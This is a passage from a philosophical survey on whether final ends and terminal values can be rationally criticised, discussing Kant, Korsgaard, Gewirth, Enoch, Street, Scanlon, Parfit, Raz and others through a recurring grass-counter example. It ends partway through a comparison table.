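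Kant's universal law test can exclude a final end only if every way of pursuing that end fails. A few ends do fail in this way, such as deceiving people with false promises for its own sake. If everyone made promises in order to deceive, nobody would be deceived, so a man with this end can't will his maxim as a law. Most terminal values, including most wicked ones, depend less on other people's good behaviour. A man who wants his enemy dead could still kill him in a world where everyone killed their enemies. To criticise him, Kant would have to say that he can't will a world in which he would be a target himself.

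Kant's example of refusing help uses this second kind of failure. A man for whom life is going well sees others struggling and decides never to help them, though he won't harm them either. Kant accepts that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this. The trouble comes from the man's own ends:

1. He has ends, and he will need other people's help to achieve some of them.
2. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his power.
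3. So, in willing his ends, he must want help to be available when he needs it.
4. In a world where nobody helped anyone, it would not be available.
5. So he can't consistently will that everyone act on his maxim.

Here the test does require an end, or something close to one. The man has to give up his policy of indifference, and Kant holds elsewhere that we have a duty to make other people's happiness one of our ends. That duty leaves open whom to help, when, and how much.

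One reply is that a sufficiently proud man might prefer failure to charity, and so could will a world without help. A Kantian can answer that the man may refuse help with particular projects, but he doesn't know what he will come to care about, and a person of limited strength can't sensibly renounce in advance every end he might need help to reach. This answer seems right about nearly everyone, but it makes the requirement depend on human weakness, so a being that could never need help would be exempt.

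A second objection is that a maxim can pass the test if it is described narrowly enough, much as Maurice's circular preferences disappeared once he described his options finely enough. The dishonest borrower could say that his maxim is to lie only when the liar has exactly his fingerprints. If everyone followed that principle, only he would lie, and lenders would go on believing promises. The natural reply is that the maxim must be the principle he really acts on, and his fingerprints have nothing to do with why he lies. That reply works against an ordinary cheat, but not against a man who sincerely thought that his fingerprints made the difference. To rule him out, we would have to say that fingerprints aren't a good reason for anything, and we would then be judging his reasons directly.

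The grass-counter's maxim of counting grass in his free time, in order to know how many blades there are, can easily be willed as a universal law, since his totals would be the same if everyone did it. But if counting is his only final end, he will help a stranger only when doing so serves the counting. He might break his leg and need help from strangers to whom he is of no use, so he can't will that everyone share his indifference. The universal law test therefore permits his counting but requires him to care about something else as well. This criticism depends on the assumption that his principle has to be fit for everyone, not on means-end reasoning or consistency. An egoist will ask why it has to be, since he could will that everyone else be helpful without being helpful himself.

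### Korsgaard's regress to humanity

Korsgaard tries to answer the egoist by starting from what happens when someone reflects on a desire. On her account, a lower animal's desires simply move it. A human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and then she needs an answer before she can go on. The argument continues:

1. To decide which desires to act on, a person needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She might value herself as a doctor, a friend or a member of a religion.
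2. She could give up any of these particular identities. But she can't do without all of them, because she would then have no reasons and could not act.
3. She has this need because she is a human being, a reflective animal, and not because she is a doctor or a friend.
4. If she takes the reasons that come from being a doctor seriously, she must also think it matters that a creature like her should live by such reasons.
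5. So, if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity.

"Humanity" here doesn't mean kindness or membership of the species. Kant identifies it with the capacity to determine our ends through rational choice.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) recalls a simpler version of the argument that she published in 1986. A rational agent can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good. Most of our ends are just things we are inclined to want, and such things aren't good in themselves. So we must think that our choosing them makes them worth pursuing. That attributes to us the power to confer value, and thus a fundamental kind of value. For example, nothing about the grass itself makes the number of blades matter. It matters because the grass-counter has made it his end, and he must think that he is the kind of being whose choices can make things matter.

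A believer in value-based reasons will object that the regress can stop earlier. The forester who thinks a wood is worth preserving whether or not anyone cares about it doesn't need to trace its value to himself. Korsgaard rejects this sort of realism on other grounds, but the regress argument depends on that rejection. A neo-Humean can also resist the regress. If Hubin is right that people can have reasons to pursue ends they don't see as good, then nobody has to look for what makes their ends good.

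Readers of the 1986 paper also objected that even if humanity is the condition of all value, it doesn't follow that humanity is valuable. Oxygen is a condition of every conversation, but people don't have to value oxygen for its own sake to enjoy talking. Korsgaard now thinks she can do without the general principle that a condition of value must itself be valuable. She says that to value a person is to treat the things that person chooses or cares about as worth pursuing. Someone who treats his own interests as worth pursuing just because they are his already values himself in this sense.

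This is a better argument, but it fits some people better than others. A mother may pursue her daughter's happiness because she thinks her daughter matters, and not see this as expressing the value she sets on herself. The argument also seems to support valuing anything that has interests, whether or not it can choose its ends rationally. Korsgaard accepts something like this, and argues that we must value all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

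If the argument succeeds up to this point, it establishes that my agency matters to me. Morality requires the further claim that agency matters, whoever the agent is. Korsgaard doesn't think that consistency can take us from the first claim to the second. If I value my humanity, consistency requires me to admit that your humanity has the same importance for you. We could still have separate reasons and remain "eternally at odds". Even if consistency did require me to treat you well, she adds, I would owe it to myself and not to you.

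Korsgaard's own argument begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. A man decides to write "S" whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else could identify. Nothing could count as using "S" wrongly, so "S" doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar. To have a reason is to be subject to a rule that one could break, and if I can bind myself by such a rule, it must be possible for me to bind others in the same way.

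She supports this with two examples. If someone calls your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will now be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse. In the second example, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. If your objection would oblige him just because you are a person, then the stranger's objection obliges you too.

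The analogy with language is the weaker part of this argument. As Korsgaard explains it, Wittgenstein's argument allows someone to have a personal language as long as others could learn it. The parallel conclusion is that reasons must be intelligible to others, and an egoist's reasons meet that condition. Each of two bidders at an auction understands why the other wants the painting, but this gives neither a reason to let the other have it.

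The stranger's question is much harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone could honestly say that he would only dislike being tormented and not resent it. But this may show only that nearly all of us already believe that people matter. A tormentor who lacked that belief and expected no consideration from anyone could continue without contradicting himself. Korsgaard answers that merely by hearing the stranger's words as words, he has acknowledged that she is someone. That is true, but the bidders also acknowledged each other as people, and this didn't make them share each other's reasons.

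Suppose a surgeon offers to turn the grass-counter into a tireless automaton that will count ten times as much grass but never choose anything again. If he only wants the grass counted, means-end reasoning favors accepting. If the first half of the argument is right, he must also value his power to set ends for its own sake, so he has a reason to refuse. The second half would give him obligations to other people, such as the child in the pond. It would not settle how to rank them against everything else, since Korsgaard says her argument leaves room for moral obligations to conflict with those that come from a person's other identities. Neither half gives him a reason not to spend an ordinary afternoon counting grass.

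### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tries to reach other people's claims without any theory of practical identity. He begins with what an agent must accept simply because she acts for a purpose. In outline, the agent reasons:

1. I am acting voluntarily for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
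4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent has the same right, for the same reason.

Gewirth calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, and thinks that any agent who denies it contradicts herself.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates the argument into higher-order logic, a formal language that can generalise about properties and propositions as well as individuals, and checks it with the proof assistant Isabelle. The conclusion follows from the formalised premises, and a laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Another program found a model in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict each other.

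To get this result, however, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is a necessary good for an agent, and is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs can't come about.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. They call this "ought implies *ought to* can".

They also had to choose a suitable kind of validity. An indexically valid sentence is true whenever anyone uses it, judged in that speaker's own situation. The standard example is "I am here now", which nobody can say falsely, although the speaker might have been somewhere else. Indexical validity suits an argument that each agent is supposed to work through in the first person, but it is weaker than truth in every possible situation.

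Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor, but the premise about necessary goods looks like a major one. In their formal language, "good" relates a purpose to a person, as in "Ann's well-being is good for Ann", but "ought" has no place for a person. The premise therefore lets the argument move from "Ann's well-being is a necessary good for Ann" to "Ann's well-being ought to be the case", and so from "my agency matters to me" to "agency matters".

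They explain the premise as a claim made from the agent's own perspective, which makes it hard to deny. Ann, who needs her well-being for everything she does, ought to protect it. But an "ought" that holds only from Ann's perspective makes no demand on Ben. To establish a right, the argument needs a stronger reading on which the "ought" also binds Ben, since a right is supposed to restrain other people. A computer check confirmed that the last step, from one agent to all agents, is ordinary logical generalisation, although it looks like the suspicious one.

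A defender of Gewirth can reply that Ann can't coherently regard her well-being as something she must have while allowing that others may take it away. Chess suggests that she can. A player might need to keep her queen to win and still accept that her opponent is entitled to take it. Her "must" is about what she needs, so it is consistent with a "may" about what someone else is permitted to do.

The premise about interference is also too strong as stated. Because it is a biconditional, it implies that whenever a person can't possibly have well-being, somebody is interfering with it, even if the person is a hermit dying of an incurable disease.

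This matters for András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle to restrain an artificial general intelligence. He argued that a machine which recognised itself and human beings as purposive agents would be logically committed to respecting our rights. The formal proof gives that result only for a machine that accepts the added premises, including the one that moves from what is good for an agent to what ought to be the case. A machine could reject that premise without inconsistency.

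If Gewirth is right, the grass-counter can't fence off the park to stop people from trampling the lawn, at least where this would damage their freedom or well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as protecting people only against interference, so the child in the pond could not demand that he rescue her unless standing by counted as interfering. Gewirth's argument doesn't rule out the grass-counter's final end, because it treats any purpose a person freely chooses as good to that person.

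### Enoch's shmagent

Even a flawless proof that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity might not satisfy someone who asked Foot's question. David Enoch argued in 2006 that a person could accept such a proof and remain indifferent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent who lacks whatever aim the constitutivist considers essential to agency. The shmagent doesn't mind if this disqualifies him from being an agent. Ferrero (2009) quotes his speech in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, including the question "But why should I be an agent?"

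Enoch compares agency to a game. Nobody can play chess while ignoring its rules, but someone pushing the pieces around for fun can say that he never wanted to play chess. The rules bind him only if he has a reason to play, and that reason doesn't come from the rules.

Ferrero thinks the comparison fails for two reasons. First, playing chess and quitting chess are just two of many ways to exercise agency, whereas agency covers everything a person does intentionally. Second, a player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but she can't step outside agency to consider whether agency is worth having, because considering reasons is something agents do. Even someone deciding whether to end her life is weighing reasons, and if she decides to do it, she must remain an agent until she has carried out her plan. So a shmagent who argues with us is already exercising the agency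 he says he doesn't care about, and a being that didn't exercise it could not raise the objection.

Enoch grants that agency may be inescapable in this sense, but replies that the shmagent could still play the game half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. He thinks the constitutivist needs a reason to be an agent, and that being unable to stop being one doesn't provide it. Similarly, a prisoner doesn't have reason to respect his prison's rules just because he can't leave.

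The prisoner, though, can judge the prison by standards he brought with him, while nobody has standards from outside agency by which to judge agency. A constitutivist could therefore say that the demand for a further reason makes no sense, and borrow Hubin's comparison with the basic rule of a legal system. Both sides would then end the chain of justification with a fact about agents that needs no further backing, though Hubin's fact differs from person to person and the constitutivist's is the same for everyone.

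This seems an adequate answer to Enoch, but it works only for features that agency can't lack. Ferrero characterises agency as the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to exchange reasons with others, and he leaves aside what substantive requirements might follow from it. The means-end rule is a good candidate, because even the shmagent chooses his words to win the argument. Valuing humanity is a much less obvious candidate. A misanthrope who considers human choices worthless, including his own, can still catch trains, pay his bills and write books defending his opinion. Korsgaard would say that he values humanity without admitting it, but she has to rely on the regress to show this, so the inescapability of agency doesn't give her independent support.

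### Street's Humean constructivism

Sharon Street accepts that agents don't need a reason to be agents, but criticises Kantians on other grounds. She and Korsgaard are both constructivists. They hold that there are no values apart from creatures that value things, and that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own standpoint as a valuer. Kantian constructivists think that certain conclusions follow from every such standpoint. Humean constructivists like Street think that valuing as such fixes no particular values, so a person's reasons depend on what she happens to value. Street accepts that this holds even for ideally coherent eccentrics, whose strange values are fully consistent with one another.

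In a 2012 paper, she argues that the claim "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" is ambiguous. It might mean that there is a reason to value humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's valuing anything, but no constructivist believes in such reasons. Or it might be a truth about concepts, like the truth that a parent must have a child. A man without children hasn't broken a rule of parenthood, since he isn't a parent. Similarly, a creature that took nothing to be a reason would not be an agent, and we could not accuse it of ignoring a reason it had.

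Kantians have offered an ambitious reply, which tries to use Street's own view against her:

1. Anyone who has an end has a reason to take the necessary means to it. Street accepts this, and considers it part of what it is to value something.
2. Some means are necessary for every end. A person has to be alive to pursue anything, for example, and she probably needs some freedom too.
3. So every agent has a reason to secure these means, whatever her particular ends are.

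According to this reply, if Street accepts the conclusion, she accepts reasons that apply to every agent regardless of what that agent values, which makes her view Kantian. If she rejects it by denying the means-end principle, she can no longer explain how anyone's values give them reasons to do anything, and she becomes a kind of sceptic.

Street can probably accept the conclusion and keep her position. The reason to stay alive is hypothetical, like Kant's advice about happiness, because it applies to everyone only through each person's own ends. It gives nobody a reason to value life for its own sake. It can also last only a short time, since a man determined to kill himself needs to stay alive only until he does it.

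Defenders of the reply concede that this result is close to trivial. They hope that a fuller account of agency will add to the list of necessary means, and that a further argument will extend each agent's concern to the agency of others. But a longer list would still contain only means, and the further argument would have to get from "my agency matters to me" to "agency matters", as Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to do.

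The grass-counter has no difficulty with this. He needs to be alive, reasonably healthy and free to enter the park in order to count, so he already takes care of all three. If the surgeon repeated his offer, and the grass-counter cared only that the grass got counted, then on Street's view he would have every reason to accept.

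## The view that values are reasons or answer to reasons

Korsgaard and Street disagree about a great deal, but both hold that nothing would have value if no creature valued anything. A forester who thinks a wood is worth preserving whether or not anyone cares about it rejects this. He thinks he noticed the wood's importance rather than created it by caring, and that he might have failed to notice it.

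If valuing always involves a thought like the forester's, Hume's argument loses its main premise, that passions represent nothing. Someone who thinks there is good reason to preserve a wood has a view about the wood, and that view may be wrong. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, claims that having an end involves believing it is worth having, at least other things being equal. He allows for exceptions, since people sometimes pursue ends against their better judgment.

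Other attitudes seem to work like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, fear is fitting when danger is near, and irrational when a person knows that what she fears is harmless. Fear is more than a belief about danger, since it also makes her heart race, but whether it is fitting still depends on the facts. A terminal value could likewise be more than a belief and still be fitting or unfitting depending on facts about what is worth caring about.

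On this view, a terminal value could be mistaken much as a belief can. A man's belief that a bridge is safe is wrong if the bridge will collapse under him, however well it fits with his other beliefs. The grass-counter's devotion would be similarly mistaken if there were no good reason to be devoted to counting grass, even though his values are coherent.

The comparison with beliefs is limited because two people with different final ends can both be right, unlike two people with contradictory beliefs. In one of Raz's examples, a reader has good reason to spend her free time on either Joseph Conrad's *Lord Jim* or Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and she makes no mistake if she picks Hardy. So a critic of the grass-counter has to show more than that other lives are also worth living.

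### Scanlon's account of value

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known account of how value and reasons are connected in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It is easiest to understand by comparison with an older view, which Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, traces to G. E. Moore. Suppose a novel is funny and perceptive about grief. On Moore's view, these features make the novel good, and its goodness may then give us reasons to read it.

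According to Scanlon, a novel's humour and perceptiveness, rather than its goodness, give us reasons to read, admire and recommend it. As Scanlon (2023) restates the idea, calling a thing good means only that it has features that give us such reasons. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it passes the role of giving reasons from goodness to other properties.

Schroeder (2006), in *Buck-Passers' Negative Thesis*, separates a positive claim about what value is from the negative claim that a thing's being valuable is not itself a reason to promote or appreciate it. The negative claim avoids counting the same reason twice. If someone gives a novel's humour and perceptiveness as reasons to read it, she doesn't seem to add a third by saying that it is also good. But if a friend with excellent taste had told her only that the novel is good, she does seem to have a reason to read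 it. A buck-passer can reply that the friend has given her evidence that the novel has features, still unknown to her, that are reasons to read it.

Scanlon's first examples of reason-giving properties were natural ones. He later accepted that normative properties can also give reasons, as when the injustice of a practice is a reason to try to change it. Heuer, in *Explaining Reasons*, distinguishes versions of the account on which the reason-giving properties are all natural, all evaluative, or some of each. This affects how a critic can argue with the grass-counter. If only natural properties give reasons, she has to ask whether some plain fact about counting, such as the fact that it yields an exact total, is a reason to do it. If evaluative properties also give reasons, she can ask whether the total is interesting, or whether an accurate count is an achievement.

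Scanlon's account of value doesn't settle whether counting grass is valuable. Liao (2009), in *The Buck-Passing Account of Value*, quotes his description of goodness and value as "purely formal, higher-order properties". Someone who calls a key the right one implies that its shape fits the lock, but doesn't say what the shape is. Similarly, someone who calls counting grass valuable implies that something about it gives us reasons, but doesn't say what. The grass-counter and his critic can both accept Scanlon's account and still disagree about whether counting has any feature that gives us reasons.

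### Reasons for wanting

On Parfit's value-based theory, reasons to want and pursue something come from the facts that make it worth wanting. Suppose a woman wants to cure her illness, and a certain drug would cure it. On a desire-based theory, her desire gives her a reason to take the drug. On Parfit's theory, her reason comes from facts such as that the illness is painful and keeps her from her work. These facts give her reasons both to want the cure and to pursue it, and she would have these reasons even if she were too depressed to want anything.

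Because most people want things that are worth having, desire-based and value-based theories usually both imply that a person has some reason to do what she wants. Parfit thinks this helps explain why so many people believe, wrongly in his view, that desires provide all our reasons. The theories differ more often on how strong a reason is. On most desire-based theories, its strength depends on how strongly the person wants the thing, while on value-based theories it depends on how much the thing is worth achieving.

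Parfit also accepts that some reasons depend on desires without coming from them. If someone has a craving for peaches, eating one will give her pleasure, and going without may distract her. The pleasure and the distraction are her reasons, and the craving matters only because it makes them possible. Rawls's original grass-counter therefore has a good reason to count, since he enjoys it. The stricter one, who would go on counting without any enjoyment, does not have this reason. If he has a reason, it must lie in the counting or in what he learns from it.

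Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires. If he is right, there can be reasons for having a final end, which Hubin denies. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit calls these reasons object-given because they lie in facts about the thing a person wants. His main example is what it is like to be in agony. He contrasts them with state-given reasons, which would lie in the effects of wanting the thing. Amelia's reason to stop caring about a healthy relationship with her mother was state-given, since the trouble came from how caring about it affected the rest of her life. An object-given reason to stop caring would have to be something wrong with the relationship itself.

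This distinction explains why means-end reasoning about final ends seemed to miss the point. A man under a regime that torments music lovers' families has a strong state-given reason to stop loving music, but he has learned nothing about music. The forester's reason concerns the wood, so it does not depend on any regime.

### Having no reason and being irrational

Someone who wants what she has no reason to want may still be rational. Parfit imagines believing falsely that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but since there is no fire, he has no reason to jump and only thinks he does. Conversely, a dangerous treatment might save a person's life although she has no idea that it would. She has most reason to take it, but given what she believes, taking it would be irrational.

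Parfit's explanation is that reasons come from the facts, whereas the rationality of a desire or an act depends on the person's beliefs. The same holds for final ends. The woman who loved a correspondent for his own sake, not knowing that somebody had invented him, had no reason to care about him, since he didn't exist. But her devotion was rational, given the letters she had received. A collector might instead treasure a painting for its own sake while convinced that it is a clumsy copy with no merit. If it is really a masterpiece, he has good reason to treasure it, but he is irrational to do so.

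Unlike the man who jumps into the canal, the grass-counter knows every relevant fact. Parfit holds that when we know the relevant facts, what we have most reason to want is also what it is most rational for us to want. So if there is no reason to devote a life to counting grass, the grass-counter is irrational to do it.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly, for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons. The grass-counter sincerely judges that counting is worth doing, so on Scanlon's usage he could be seriously mistaken about reasons without being irrational. The dispute is partly about a word, but also about which mistakes excuse a person. Parfit excuses someone who is wrong about whether there is a fire, but not someone who has all the ordinary facts and is wrong about what they are reasons for.

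Mistakes in reasoning suggest that this second kind of error isn't always irrational. A gambler is irrational if he knows the result of every past spin and still thinks that ten losses in a row make a win more likely. But a mathematician who knows all the axioms isn't irrational for overlooking a difficult theorem. Errors about what is worth wanting may vary in the same way, so a critic who shows that an end lacks reasons must still show that it is irrational.

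### Quinn's radios

Warren Quinn argued that desires can't be the source of reasons. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, but not in order to hear music or the news. Quinn couldn't see how this disposition gave the man even a weak reason to turn on radios, even when doing so had no downside. If a desire is just a disposition to act, as some philosophers have thought, it is hard to see why any other desire would give someone a reason to act.

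Hubin agrees about the radios but denies that the example is a problem for neo-Humeans. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, to get tongue-tied around celebrities and to lose their temper with an ex-spouse, and nobody concludes that they value these things. A bare disposition isn't yet valuing, so it unsurprisingly gives no reasons. Hubin adds that he knows of no neo-Humean who thinks otherwise, and that Quinn himself described the disposition as only one element of a favourable attitude.

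This seems right, but it leaves open what else the attitude needs. Hubin considers adding a warm feeling about radios that are on, and regret at missed chances to turn one on. He suspects Quinn would have thought that nothing a neo-Humean could plausibly add would make the disposition a source of reasons.

That suspicion has some support. If the man enjoys turning on radios, he plainly has a reason to do it, but Parfit can say that the enjoyment gives him the reason. If he thinks it worthwhile, he values it as the forester values the wood, but that opinion could be false. To test Hubin's view, we need a man who cares wholeheartedly about turning on radios, gets no pleasure from it, and has no opinion about whether it is worth caring about. Few people will have a firm intuition about whether such a man has a reason to cross the street to turn on a silent radio.

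Hubin doesn't need that intuition, because by "a reason" he means only a relation between an action and what the man values, and he doesn't treat that relation as a recommendation. Quinn's example therefore works best against people who think desires provide reasons with more authority than Hubin gives them.

### Whether adopting a goal creates a reason

Raz raises a similar doubt about goals. He assumes that some things have value, such as a beautiful piece of music or a canoe trip down the Colorado River, and that their value gives everyone a reason to engage with them. Under what he calls the facilitative principle, a person who has an undefeated reason to do something, meaning one that no other reason overrides, also has a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible.

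On this principle, people can have reasons to take means to ends they don't have. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old child isn't one of her ends. Raz finds it hard to deny that she has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to say that she has a reason to feed him but no reason to buy the food.

John Broome objects that the principle generates absurd reasons. A person who has reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon could do so by eating lunch or by killing herself, and surely she has no reason at all to kill herself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz replies that she may have such a reason, though other reasons vastly outweigh it. He points out that a reason against doing something, however strong, doesn't show that there is no reason for it. Some philosophers make the same reply about killing the old don who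 blocks every reform.

People can have reasons to take the means to an end they don't have, but Raz denies that having an end is enough to give them such reasons. A man who makes it his goal to kill an innocent person doesn't gain a reason to buy poison. Raz says he used wicked goals only as a vivid illustration. The underlying problem is that a person's having a goal is just one more fact about the world. A tree's leaning north gives Raz no reason to go north, and he can't see why his own intention to go north should be any different. The intention is more likely than the tree to get him there, but this difference in effects doesn't mean that it justifies going.

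He also appeals to how things look to someone who has a goal. A sick man takes his medicine because the illness threatens his health, not because he has made recovery his goal. The threat to his health is his reason both for having the end and for taking the means.

Goals still matter on Raz's account because they can affect existing reasons. There is little point in buying a rare stamp unless you collect stamps. For someone trying to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th is crucial, while for anyone else it is only a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. But a goal has this effect only if it is worth pursuing and the person has it, which answers the worry about creating reasons out of nothing. If grass-counting is worthwhile, the grass-counter's commitment to it gives him a reason that other people lack to buy a clicker; otherwise it gives him none.

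Raz then has to explain what is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. He says that her rational capacities aren't working properly, and that this fault isn't specific to reasoning about means and ends. A teacher who believes he should care about teaching well, but doesn't, shows weakness of will in failing to adopt an end. If he does care, and believes commenting on essays is essential to good teaching, but can't bring himself to do it, he shows the same weakness in failing to take a means. Both failures violate the same standards, so Raz calls the idea of a distinct instrumental rationality a myth.

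Sobel accepts Raz's separation of reasons from rationality but rejects the step of abolishing the category of instrumental rationality. If the same mistake occurs with ends and with means, we could widen the category to include both. It would then cover people who fail to follow their own advice. We can check whether someone follows through on her own conclusions without knowing whether they are right, which Sobel compares to checking whether an argument is valid without knowing whether its premises are true.

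Sobel also describes a person who thinks it is crazy to go to a party, decides to go anyway, and forgets to bring beer. Forgetting the beer is a practical mistake, but it is hard to describe as a failure to respond to what she considers worthwhile, since she doesn't consider the party worthwhile.

Raz replies that Sobel's wider category is only a new name for practical rationality in general. He adds that recommending is something one person does for another. Someone who keeps wavering over her ends, he says, hasn't made up her mind, so she has no advice to ignore. He also denies that it is always irrational not to intend a means one believes necessary. A smoker may intend to quit, believe that the only way is to stop all at once, and still be working up the nerve to start.

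The smoker example shows that a rule about means has to allow people some time, but a defender of the rule could easily add that allowance. The party example is harder for Raz to explain. He might say that forgetting the beer is like dropping things or mixing up left and right, which he doesn't count as failures of rationality. But suppose she remembers the beer, still intends to bring some, and walks past the shop without stopping. She is now as irrational as the woman with the car, and she isn't ignoring anything she considers a good reason for going to the party. This suggests that people can fail in pursuing their ends whatever they think of those ends, which is roughly what Sobel wanted to preserve.

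Even so, Sobel's success here would not protect final ends from criticism, because a standard for how well people follow through on their conclusions leaves open whether those conclusions were right. Sobel's more important point is that subjectivism, the view that an agent's contingent concerns ground all her reasons, is an account of what Raz calls reasons, not a rival account of follow-through. Many subjectivists appeal to what a person would care about if she were far better informed. They can accept the facilitative principle and disagree with Raz only about what is valuable.

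Raz admits that his case against goal-based reasons isn't conclusive and partly depends on how one sees things. He mainly argues that nobody has shown that goals provide reasons. A subjectivist can reply that Raz hasn't shown that value provides them either, since he assumes it at the start. Raz's best answer is the case of Annabel. If she would remain indifferent to her child however much she learned, a subjectivist has to say that her only reason to feed him is the effect on her career, and most people will find that harder to believe than anything in Raz's theory.

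### Acting for the sake of a value

K. L. Sylvan agrees with Raz that we can do without instrumental rationality, but thinks that practical reasoning has its own structure, which Raz leaves out. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan argues that acting for the sake of values holds a person's plans together, and that many of these values are not goals to bring about.

When someone knocks before entering a friend's room, knocking is what respecting the friend's privacy amounts to on that occasion. She isn't using it as a method of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world. Sylvan also describes a scarf that its owner cherishes because a friend gave it to her. She values it because of the friendship, so its value to her isn't ultimate. But she has warmer scarves to wear and doesn't use this one as a means to anything.

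On the resulting picture, a person's ultimate values lead to broad intentions, and these lead to narrower ones:

1. Someone values equality and liberty.
2. For their sake, she intends to relate to other people as democratic equals.
3. She then intends the particular actions that are part of doing this, or that put her in a position to do it.

Sylvan has two main reasons for preferring this picture. First, "for the sake of" covers more cases than "in order to". A man who goes to the fridge in order to get milk also goes for the sake of getting milk, but someone who acts for a friend's sake need not be trying to produce anything. Second, treating one's own actions purely as means is alienating. People who work only for pay, at tasks they see no value in, often have to manipulate themselves into doing them. Sylvan thinks full rationality shouldn't require people to see their actions this way.

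This view fits the scarf and the sandwich very well but is less convincing about Nora at the dentist. She sees nothing to value in the drilling, which is only a way to stop the pain, and she could think of it that way without feeling alienated. Sylvan also holds that skilfully carrying out an activity one considers meaningless involves no practical rationality, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the reluctant party guest who walks past the shop.

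If Sylvan's account is right, we should describe a final end as a value for whose sake a person acts, which she must find meaningful, rather than as an end she promotes, which can look like an arbitrary target. The grass-counter meets this standard because the test is whether his actions have meaning from his own point of view, and counting for its own sake means everything to him. Sylvan is explicit that the account concerns structural rationality, and that an act can be rational relative to the agent's values even if there are conclusive objections to those values. Sylvan leaves open whether the structure of the account excludes any values, but suspects that nobody can meaningfully act for the ultimate sake of usefulness.

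### What a reason could be

Scanlon explains value in terms of reasons, while Raz starts from value and holds that it gives people reasons. On either view, how far someone can criticize a final end depends on what reasons are.

Parfit thinks that facts about reasons are irreducibly normative. We can say that a reason "counts in favour of" something, but he thinks this phrase just means "is a reason for", and that the concept can't be explained in other terms. If he is right, there can be a truth, independent of what anybody wants, about whether counting grass is worth devoting a life to, and the grass-counter can be wrong about it. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out. If two thoughtful people know everything about grass and still disagree, neither can propose an experiment to settle the matter.

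Other philosophers believe that facts about reasons are natural facts, which the sciences could in principle study. According to Parfit, many desire-based theories take this form. On one version, having a reason to do something consists in the fact that doing it might fulfill one of the person's present desires. On another, it consists in the fact that she would be motivated to do it after informed deliberation. A critic could then fault a final end only by appealing to the person's other desires, or to what would motivate her if she knew more and thought harder.

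But a naturalist could also identify reasons with facts that have nothing to do with the agent's desires, such as facts about what reduces suffering. Annabel would then have a reason to feed her child even if she didn't want to. Yet she could accept that food would reduce the child's suffering, and that some philosophers call such facts "reasons", and still be as unmoved as Foot's club member is by the smoking-room rule.

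Constructivists think reasons come from the agent's standpoint, so a critic can condemn an end for everyone only if every standpoint rules it out. Kantians believe this is true of some ends. On Street's version, the critic has to find a reason against counting grass in the grass-counter's own values.

Expressivists think that claims about reasons don't describe facts. When a critic says that there is no reason to count grass, she expresses an attitude, such as a plan not to live like that. She can still criticise final ends as freely as Parfit does, and can even say that counting would be pointless whatever she thought of it, since that expresses an attitude too. But the grass-counter can express the opposite attitude, and on this view there is no independent fact that either of them has missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for anyone who takes this view only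 about practical reasons. Evidence gives us reasons for belief, which seem just as normative as reasons for action, so expressivists may have to treat claims about evidence the same way.

J. L. Mackie went further in *Ethics* (1977) and argued that there are no objective values. He thought such values would have to be very strange, because they would bind people regardless of what those people wanted. He believed that people who make ordinary moral judgments are claiming that such values exist, and that these claims are therefore false. He didn't extend this conclusion to advice about means. In a passage that Raz quotes, he explains that the "ought" in such advice is "contingent upon the desire". Hampton argues that even this "ought" needs an explanation.

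If Mackie is right, there is no truth about what is objectively worth wanting, so no final end, including the grass-counter's, can conflict with such a truth. But if valuing something involves taking there to be reason for it, and the reasons people have in mind are objective ones, then everyone who values anything for its own sake has a false belief. The nurse who devotes herself to her patients is making the same mistake as the grass-counter. Because this criticism applies equally to every final end, it gives nobody a reason to give up one rather than another.

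### Why a desire-based theorist can agree

Desire-based theorists can accept the slogan that values are reasons, even though it sounds like a rejection of Hume. Sobel says that subjectivists such as Bernard Williams, who tied a person's reasons to her existing motivations, want to show that some things really are valuable for an agent and give her reasons. They can even adopt Scanlon's definition and say that counting grass is valuable for the grass-counter because it has properties that give him reasons, and that those properties give him reasons because he cares about them.

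Deciding that reasons are natural or irreducible doesn't settle the matter either. Parfit points out that a desire-based theory can take a non-reductive form, on which it is a further, irreducibly normative truth that a person's desires give her reasons. There are therefore at least four positions, and they lead to different conclusions about the stricter grass-counter:

| | Reasons depend on his desires | Reasons depend on what is worth wanting |
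|---|---|---|
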